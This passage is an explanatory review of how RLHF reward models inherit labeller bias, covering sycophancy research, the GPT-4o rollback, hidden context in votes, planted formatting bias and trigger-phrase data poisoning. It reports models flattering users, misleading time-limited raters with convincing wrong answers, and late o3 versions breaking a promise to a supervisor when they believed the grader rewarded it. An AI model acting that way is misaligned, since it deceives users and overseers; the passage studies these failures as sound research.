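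Hedging takes words, so penalizing length also penalizes caution, and the reward model already favoured confident answers. Some of the lost accuracy may also come directly from brevity. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, even if the score includes the true reward of every answer. The outcome also depends on which language model developers then optimize. The researchers recommend optimizing at least two different language models against the corrected reward model and checking the new answers for changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness.

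## Sycophancy and what an unlimited reward model would learn

Sycophancy is harder to measure than a bias toward length, because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In the audit by Fein and colleagues, the larger Skywork reward model favoured agreement with mistaken users less often than the smaller one. But if labellers prefer agreement with false claims, a reward model that fits their votes better will eventually reward it more.

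### What people's comparisons reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, define sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published from its early work on chatbots. GPT-4 described how each pair of answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression that predicted which answer people preferred from all the features at once, so the weight on each feature shows its effect with the others held fixed.

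The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out votes, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (72%). Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Labellers also rewarded truthfulness. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so agreeing with the user would raise an even chance to about 56% at most.

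That is a small effect on one vote, but optimization can magnify it. A 56% win rate corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.24. In Zhao's exact optimum, with a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, this advantage multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by about 11.

Newer data suggest that the preference for agreeable answers varies widely between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to rate how far answers in three datasets validated the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. Community Alignment, the newest of the three, contains votes from annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

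| Comparisons | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with a claim by the user | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore justified, because the user was right. The clearest sign of label bias is the 23.4-point gap in favor of agreement in Chatbot Arena when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Unlike the 2023 regression, these figures are not adjusted for other qualities of the answers, so some of the gap may come from corrections that were curt or badly written.

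A reward model too weak to tell valid claims from invalid ones can learn only the average preference for agreement across both. If it were trained on Community Alignment, it would slightly reward agreement even with users who are wrong. The votes on invalid moral claims in that dataset lean against agreement, so extra capacity would help. But a better reward model trained on Chatbot Arena could learn that voters like agreement with invalid moral claims even more than agreement in general.

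Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can tell a persuasive falsehood from the truth. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each prompt, they had an AI model write one answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user with an explanation. The agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 drafts according to one of Anthropic's reward models, so they were unusually convincing. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

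The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 chatbot had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the agreeing answer 45% of the time. It also preferred agreeing answers to corrections without an explanation 95% of the time, but that is weaker evidence of a preference for agreement, because those corrections were also much less informative.

Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds: changing an answer to suit the user, and repeating a user's mistake. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that the user claimed to like. The reward model was trained on AI judgements of harmlessness as well as human judgements of helpfulness, so these results don't isolate the effect of the human judgements.

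Sharma and colleagues added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. With this addition, the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers. Since the model already had the capacity to favor these answers, a lack of parameters can't explain all of its preference for agreement.

The votes also don't account for all the sycophancy of finished chatbots. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before any chatbot training to the released versions. All the base models already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. They mostly did not drop a correct answer when the user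 said "Are you sure?" That behaviour appeared during later training, which includes imitation of example answers as well as learning from preferences. Because developers build reward models from pretrained language models, a reward model might also inherit some deference that its labellers never showed.

### From biased votes to a biased reward

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what a reward model would learn if it could represent any scoring rule and had unlimited votes on every kind of answer. Such a model would have no estimation or coverage error, and a larger network could not remove any error that remains.

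Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. For any pair with one answer of each kind, let P be the probability that a labeller prefers the agreeing one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that preference:

B = average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

The average weights each answer by how often the starting language model gives it. B is 0.41 if the agreeing answer gets 60% of the votes in every mixed pair, and −0.41 if it gets 40% in every mixed pair.

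Suppose the votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some set of scores. An unlimited reward model then reproduces every vote share exactly, which means that for each pair

r(agreeing answer) − r(correcting answer) = log(P / (1 − P)).

When both sides are averaged over all mixed pairs, the average reward of agreeing answers minus that of correcting answers equals B. The learned reward therefore favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive. Pairs of two agreeing answers or two corrections do not affect this result.

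The other half of the argument concerns the language model. If p is its initial share of agreeing answers and β is the price of KL divergence, then for large β, when optimization is weak,

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ p(1 − p) × B / β.

With p = 0.3, B = 0.41 and β = 4, the share of agreeing answers rises from 30% to about 32%. If a language model already puts nearly all its probability on the correct answer, p is close to zero and the reward has almost no agreeing answers to amplify.

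B is an average of log-odds, so it can have the opposite sign from the average vote. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each win 60% of the votes against any correction, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1%. Agreeing answers then win 54% of votes overall, but B is −0.09, because the log-odds of the rare heavy losses outweigh those of the many narrow wins. The reward model therefore gives agreeing answers a lower average reward than corrections.

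Very weak optimization would then reduce agreement slightly. Stronger optimization mostly selects among the highest-reward answers, which include the narrow winners but not the fawning answers. With β = 1, agreement would rise from 50% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues construct an example of the opposite reversal, in which a few corrections have extremely high rewards, so agreement rises under weak optimization and falls under strong optimization. The sign of B therefore determines the direction of the change in agreement only when optimization is weak.

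### What changes as the fit improves

Real reward models don't reproduce the votes exactly. Let ε be the average gap, over mixed pairs, between the true probability that the agreeing answer wins and the probability that the reward model implies. Suppose also that all these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, so that no contest is completely one-sided. Shapira and colleagues prove that

average reward advantage of agreement ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)).

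The last term appears because log-odds change faster than probabilities. A small error in a probability p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, and this factor is largest at the edges of the permitted range. The learned reward is therefore guaranteed to favour agreement when B exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 5 percentage points, the guarantee applies only if B exceeds 0.56, meaning that agreement wins about 64% of the votes in every mixed pair. If the error shrinks to 1 point, the threshold drops to 0.11, or about 53% of the votes. As ε approaches zero, any positive bias in the votes is certain to reach the reward.

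A less accurate reward model isn't necessarily less sycophantic. The bound only guarantees a minimum, and a poor fit could just as well exaggerate the labellers' bias. The same argument about log-odds gives an upper limit of B + ε/(δ(1 − δ)), so the reward moves towards B from either side as the error shrinks. Greater accuracy therefore makes a reward model less sycophantic if it rewarded agreement more than the labellers did, and more sycophantic if it rewarded agreement less.

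Shapira and colleagues state the theorem for a reward model with unlimited capacity, whose only error arises because no single set of scores matches all the votes. Their proof uses only the size of the error, so the bound also covers errors from a small network or too few labels. More parameters can remove those errors, but not the error caused by conflicts within the votes. In one constructed case with four possible answers, the votes have a B of +0.32, but the best-fitting scores rate agreement 0.07 below correction.

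### Testing for the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement in practice. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the assistant's first answer. In one prompt, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guessed that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

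The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, which had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The models also differed in design and training data, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size, but it shows no benefit from a nearly twentyfold increase in parameters.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and ran best-of-n with a different language model. As n increased, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. Some match was expected, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the answers came from different language models, so the result shows that a tilt measured on one model's answers carries over to another's.

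The experiment leaves the first half of the theory untested, because the team measured the rewards but not the votes behind them. Higher rewards for agreement could have come from biased votes or from a reward model's mistakes in learning from unbiased ones. The instructions may also have changed the tone of the answers. A reward model that gives higher rewards to confident, encouraging text would then seem to favour agreement, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. A few prompts may have no wrong answer to agree with. In one, the user asks the assistant's favourite colour and guesses blue.

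They also conjecture that the bias comes from labellers preferring answers that match their own beliefs. If so, votes should favour sycophancy most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person holds the mistaken belief. Chatbot Arena works this way, and the high figure that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report there for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture. But the three datasets also differ in their subjects, voters and instructions.

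### An example in which a better fit does harm

In the first worked example, label bias wasted some of the selection pressure but did no damage of its own. Flattery can be worse, because it makes an answer less useful to the person who receives it. Suppose answers vary in quality Q and flattery F, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and

label target = Q + F

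intended reward = Q − F/2.

Labellers like flattery as much as they like quality, while each unit of flattery really costs half a unit of quality.

The first case is a small reward model that can recognize quality but not flattery, so its proxy reward is Q. On average, best-of-1,000 picks an answer with quality 3.24 standard deviations above the mean and average flattery. The intended reward and the label target both rise by 3.24.

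A larger reward model that fits the labels perfectly has the proxy reward Q + F, with a standard deviation of √2. Best-of-1,000 now gains 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 on the label target. Quality and flattery have equal variance, so each contributes half the gain, or 2.29. The intended reward rises by only 2.29 − 2.29/2 = 1.15, so almost two thirds of the benefit is lost even though the larger model has no fit error.

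The small model can judge quality poorly and still produce the larger intended gain. If independent noise with variance v is added to its score, its intended gain falls to 3.24/√(1 + v), which stays above 1.15 until the noise has seven times the variance of quality.

If each unit of flattery reduced quality by 1.5 units instead of 0.5, optimizing the perfectly fitted model would lower the intended reward by 1.15. The proxy reward and the label target would still rise together to 4.58.

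A small reward model might also make the opposite mistake and overvalue flattery, if flattery is easier to detect than quality. The general case is a proxy reward of Q + wF, where w is the weight on flattery. Best-of-1,000 then gains 3.24(1 + w)/√(1 + w²) on the label target and 3.24(1 − w/2)/√(1 + w²) in intended reward:

| Weight on flattery (w) | Gain on label target | Gain in intended reward |
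|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (matches the intended reward) | 1.45 | 3.62 |
| 0 (blind to flattery) | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 0.5 | 4.35 | 2.17 |
| 1 (matches the labels) | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| 2 (overvalues flattery) | 4.35 | 0.00 |

Moving w from 2 to 1 raises the intended gain from 0 to 1.15, while moving it from 0 to 1 lowers the gain from 3.24 to 1.15. Both changes improve the fit to the labels, so predicting how a larger reward model will affect the intended reward requires knowing whether the smaller model's w is above or below 1.

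WorldPM's results suggest that small reward models favour style more than the labels do. If so, making the model larger helps at first. The fall in sycophancy between the two Skywork models suggests a similar pattern, though nobody has measured the bias in the votes behind them. The example also assumes that the larger model ends at w = 1, but large pretrained models sometimes don't copy their labellers' mistakes.

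To correct a reward that favours agreement, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from every answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that stops optimization from raising the share of such answers:

penalty = β × log(M₁ / M₀), or zero if that is negative,

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among agreeing answers and M₀ the average among correcting ones. If all agreeing answers had the same reward and all corrections had another, the penalty would equal the difference. Among all the language models in which agreement doesn't increase, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary training.

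The team proved this but didn't train a model with the penalty. Applying it requires a detector that recognizes agreement and a way to know which claims are false. The language model may also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

### When labellers disagree for hidden reasons

So far, the label target has been a single scoring rule that the votes express on average. When labellers want different things, there may be no rule that matches all the vote shares. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns in that case. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the labeller's identity, beliefs or instructions.

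Like Shapira and colleagues, they assume unlimited data and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. They also assume that labellers compare every pair of answers equally often. They prove that the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average probability of beating another answer. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate more points for each rival a voter ranks below them.

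This can differ from majority opinion. For example, three of every five labellers might rank answer A first, B second and C last, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A beats each of the others head to head, but B has the highest Borda count, so an unlimited reward model gives B the highest score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the known defects that preference learning inherits from the Borda rule. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, the same labellers' choices would have trained a reward model that gives A the highest score. A larger network can't remove this dependence on which answers people compared.

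Votes also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly need that information.

Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it benefits users by 3.2 units on average, but 80% of the votes go against it. A reward model that fits the votes perfectly will score the answer without the grant about 1.4 higher. The model has no fit error, and every labeller answered honestly and correctly for themselves, so the label error comes entirely from how the votes were combined.

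The problem disappears if each answer's value varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other answers. The learned ranking then matches the ranking by average benefit, and the disagreement behaves like label noise. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that uses only comparisons can recover the ranking by average benefit in every case, even from unlimited votes.

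If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture is right, sycophancy can arise in the same way, and the hidden context is whether a labeller shares the user's misconception. If 60% of labellers share it and vote for the answer that agrees with it, while the other 40% vote for the correction, B is 0.41 and the reward favours agreement, even though nobody meant to reward flattery.

Hidden context did measurable harm in HH-RLHF, where some labellers chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data and one on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the harmlessness model and 25% for the combined model.

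They then trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that labellers disagreed or judged by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of this range reduced the rate of preference for harmful answers to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. Both kinds of model were trained on the same votes, so the improvement came from keeping information about disagreement that is lost in a single score. Like the penalty for disagreement within an ensemble, this method doesn't correct a bias that all labellers share.

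### The GPT-4o rollback

The best-known case of sycophancy in a product occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company completed the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

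According to OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

OpenAI's tests before release help identify which error occurred. The company offered the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. If the reward had merely been a poor measure of what users approve of, their approval would probably have stalled or fallen, so this result suggests that the update did deliver more of what the ratings measured. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the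 company gave more weight to the users' response. None of its release checks tested specifically for sycophancy.

This is more consistent with label error than with fit error, but it was not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It published no comparison of training with and without the ratings. Users who give thumbs-up ratings also judge one answer at a time, usually to their own question, so their ratings may be more biased than comparisons by paid labellers. The primary reward signal had apparently restrained sycophancy, though OpenAI did not say how much of that signal came from human votes.

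The company also didn't disclose the size of any reward model involved, so we can't tell from this episode whether a larger one would have done better. Training a larger model to predict the same thumbs-up ratings would also have pushed it towards scoring agreeable answers higher.

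## Experiments that measure quality separately from the labels

OpenAI's test users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could not detect the problem from their approval. Detecting label error requires a standard that the labellers did not set, such as an answer key or pairs of answers that differ only in something that shouldn't matter.

### Raters with a time limit

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on human approval improves answers or only makes wrong answers harder to recognize. They used two tasks with known solutions. In QuALITY, a reading test, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. People with no time limit had determined the right answer. In APPS, a set of programming problems, a program counted as correct only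 if it passed every official test for the problem, an average of 34 tests.

The training rewards imitated human judgement. For the reading test, the team tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments, and a general one, trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest official tests. Raters in a pilot study had worked similarly, writing two or three simple tests per program. This reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters. Raters' verdicts correlated at only 0.49 with true correctness.

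The team trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO. They then paid 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The raters had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
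|---|---|---|---|
| Change in answers approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The last row includes only questions that the language model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase reflects more convincing answers rather than a different mix of questions. With the task-specific reward, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

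The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote more varied tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the model's wrong programs often passed every test the raters wrote, and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In one example, the raters rejected a program from before training that passed 58% of the official tests but accepted one from after training that passed 27%.

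If Wen and colleagues had used only these raters as judges, they would have reported an improvement in all three cases. The programming task shows label error most clearly because its reward was a fixed rule rather than a trained network. Like the raters, the rule checked only easy cases, and a larger reward model could not have corrected that flaw. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the wrong answers misled raters far less often.

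### A reward model that never saw the story

The reading results have a simpler explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The language model received the passage, but shortened so much that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers against the passage. In a rerun of the original set-up, the trained language models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

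Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the models the full passage.

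A passage missing from the reward model's input causes an unusual kind of fit error, which neither more parameters nor more votes would remove. In the repaired run, where the reward model could see the text, training on Chatbot Arena votes led to more correct answers, so any biases in those votes did not prevent progress on this task.

The critique does not overturn the finding that the original raters approved more wrong answers, an increase that could be detected only by checking against the answer key. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retest the task-specific reward model. For programming, they found that the training setup cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the training. Still, the size of the original increase is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads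 people.

### A few hundred biased pairs

Another way to study label error is to plant a known bias in the labels and look for it afterwards. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) did this with an 8-billion-parameter reward model in *From Lists to Emojis*. They began with comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and removed every pair containing the formatting they wanted to study. Then they added a few pairs of the same answer with and without the formatting, and labelled the formatted version as preferred.

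The test used 200 new pairs of answers for each type of formatting. Both answers in a pair have the same content, so an unbiased reward model should choose the formatted one about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Chooses the bold version | Chooses the list version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

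With 200 test pairs, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the overall effect is much larger. An addition of 0.7% is a few hundred pairs.

So few pairs were enough because every remaining vote that involved bold text favoured it. The reward model could therefore keep lowering its loss on those pairs by giving bold text more weight. Ordinary data would also contain votes against bold text, which would limit that weight. Suppose bold text decides 1,000 votes and 600 of them favour it. The best-fitting weight is then log(600/400), or 0.41, and adding 100 biased votes raises it only to log(700/400), or 0.56. The experiment shows how easily a reward model acquires a bias about a feature that is rare in its data, but not that 1% of the votes can overturn a preference when the other 99% also contain evidence about it.

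Language models then picked up the bias from the reward models. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n exploited it, and that DPO on answers ranked by the reward model increased the use of bold text and lists. The bias kept growing over repeated rounds of DPO and PPO, in which the reward model scores fresh answers as the language model changes. A single round with 60,000 prompts produced about as much bias as one with 20,000.

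Reward models can also learn preferences for style that don't come from the labellers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people and reward models on pairs that isolate one superficial feature at a time. On average, such features had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. People mildly disliked the features, but a reward model can still learn to favour them if they happen to be more common among the preferred answers in its training data. Comparisons that vary only the feature could correct this fit error.

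### Size and label bias together

Zhang and colleagues kept the reward model at one size, so their results don't show whether a larger network would have resisted the planted bias or learned it sooner. Testing this would require training reward models of several sizes on labels with a known bias, optimizing against each, and judging the answers by a separate standard. No published experiment appears to do all of this.

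The closest experiment is *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), which studies deliberate tampering with preference data. Fu and colleagues altered 3% of a dataset so that the preferred answer mentioned a particular brand or political subject whenever the prompt contained a certain phrase. They then trained 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on it. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the planted mentions became 8 percentage points more common at 0.5 billion parameters, 31 points at 7 billion, 78 points at 14 billion and 54 points at 32 billion. A 9-billion-parameter model from the Yi family hardly changed. However, the study used DPO rather than separate reward models, and a rule tied to one phrase differs from a habit that affects all of a labeller's votes.

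*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) changed the training labels of two separate reward models, but mainly by swapping them at random. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for a DeBERTa model and 33% for Gemma-2-2B, which is larger but also has a different architecture. Swapping half the labels left them with no information, yet the correlation between score and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39. A preference for long answers can therefore arise without one in the labels.

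A third comparison varies reward model size and keeps the labels fixed. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports results for three open reward models on RM-Bench, a test that pairs better and worse answers written in different styles.

| Reward model | Better answer is more polished | Better answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 87% correct | 46% correct |
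| 7 billion parameters | 88% correct | 50% correct |
| 70 billion parameters | 93% correct | 52% correct |

The largest model was the most accurate in both columns, but each model lost about 40 points when the worse response had the favored style. Extra parameters improved the judgement of content but did not make it noticeably less dependent on style. The three models had different training data, so it is unclear how much of this dependence on style came from their labels.

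### Rubrics that cannot express the bias

Mahmoud and colleagues showed that a strong judge with an incomplete rubric can lead training astray. A rubric's limits can also be useful. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a rubric to restrict what a reward model could learn from biased labels. They turned the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models into 329 criteria, of which their experiments used 89. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

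reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈₉s₈₉

The researchers fitted the weights to rankings of answers by AI models. Unlike the parameters of a neural reward model, each weight has a plain meaning, and developers can change it.

Gaebler and colleagues had language models recommend one of two jobs to a person, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. They reversed a growing share of the labels that went against the gender stereotype, then used each reward model to choose the answers on which a language model would train. As the labels became more biased, the share of stereotypical recommendations rose substantially with neural reward models but changed little with rubric rewards. The same pattern appeared in film recommendations, which were not part of the training. The standard for judging the recommendations doesn't depend on the labels, because recommendations that ignore a person's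 gender match the stereotype half the time.

The rubric had a criterion for treating comparable people differently, but none for which gender benefits. A weighted sum of such criteria can penalize unequal treatment, but it can't directly represent a rule such as steering women towards nursing. The designers had in effect introduced an approximation error that cancelled the label error, as in the earlier example of a reward model that couldn't detect flattery. A network flexible enough to fit every label loses this protection. This is direct evidence that fitting biased labels more closely can make the outcome worse, although the experiment compared kinds of reward model rather than sizes. The rubric could also reproduce the bias if any of its other criteria correlated with the stereotype.

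The rubric did include a criterion for sycophancy, so its weight could reflect a bias in the rankings. When Google's Gemma 3 ranked the answers, the fitted weight was positive, which rewarded sycophancy even though the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this and replace the reward with a penalty. After training, the models' ratings of a poem or a mathematical solution depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. The improvement extended to arguments, which the models had not trained on, but the user's opinion still had some effect.

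In both results, label error was removed rather than moved elsewhere, as far as the tests could detect. The information needed to remove it came from the people who wrote and checked the criteria, not from the labels. But the language models only imitated the best answers from a fixed set, so they had little opportunity to find faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Gaebler and colleagues leave open what would happen under reinforcement learning.

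### Corrections that move the error

Most proposed fixes keep the neural reward model and subtract one unwanted preference. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty that made answers shorter but also more confident and less accurate. A correction can have this effect even if the reward model treats confidence the same way as before.

Suppose a proxy reward gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. Hedging takes words, so let the two features have a correlation of −0.5 among the starting model's answers. If they are normally distributed, the exact optimum that Zhao derived shifts the average of each feature by its covariance with the proxy reward, divided by β. With β = 1:

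| Proxy reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length + confidence | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Confidence only | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Removing the reward for length doubles the rise in confidence, because the preference for long answers had been holding confidence down. A test that checks only whether the reward model still scores longer answers higher would show complete success and miss the larger rise in confidence.

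In the experiment with the real penalty, accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a standard multiple-choice benchmark wouldn't have detected the harm. The models' stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether they were right. The chance that a correct answer carried more confidence than an incorrect one fell from 72% to 65%. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, although a length penalty might favour it. In a separate set of 14,375 answers to people describing personal conflicts, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

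Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that estimates the effect of length by local regression and subtracts it. Across five reward models and answers to many prompts, the correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. But developers choose among answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison four of the five models penalized length on a set of general instructions after the correction. Three of them penalized it more strongly than they had favoured or penalized it before.

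The same kind of correction had an uneven effect on the RM-Bench results. It brought the 2-billion-parameter model close to balance, with 70% accuracy when the better answer was more polished and 67% when it was plainer. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it replaced a bias toward polish with a bias toward plainness. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the better answer was more polished and rose from 50% to 80% when it was plainer, while overall accuracy stayed at 71%. Zhang and colleagues describe another case in which developers retrained a reward model to remove several biases, and its rate of choosing the version with a list rose from 68.5% to 84%.

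Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on such corrections and found none that reported enough to rule out this kind of substitution. Five showed the true reward falling in at least one setting, two of them only after the retest. Twelve others showed an improvement in optimized answers but didn't measure enough other biases to establish whether another had replaced the first.

These corrections adjust the score itself, so they apply equally to a bias from the labels and one from poor fit. But they add no information about which answers are better. If the labels also favor unwarranted confidence, removing the preference for length leaves that error in place and can give it more influence.

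### Models that aim at the grader

So far, the language model has not needed to know that a reward exists to exploit errors in it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training also makes a model pursue what it believes its grader will reward. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at four points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

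The researchers trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader preferred one thing and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preferences that version follows more. Most of the tests concerned trivial choices in code, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither party's preference was better.

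On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, though the trend was strong on some tests and weak or mixed on others. When the documents set other parties against each other, the difference between copies changed comparatively little during the run, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. This table shows how often the model broke its promise.

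| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty thus depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

This matters for label error because a language model that pursues its grader's approval behaves as intended only where the grader is right. If the grader is a reward model that fits its labels perfectly, such a model would follow the labellers' errors even where it could tell that the developers wanted something else.

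The evidence is indirect because the experiment included no biased human votes and did not vary any reward model. The grader in the documents was an automatic scorer of code, and its conflict with the developers was invented. Later versions might also have learned the documents' contents better, but Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other explanations they examined accounted for the trend.

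## Whether a strong model copies its labellers' mistakes

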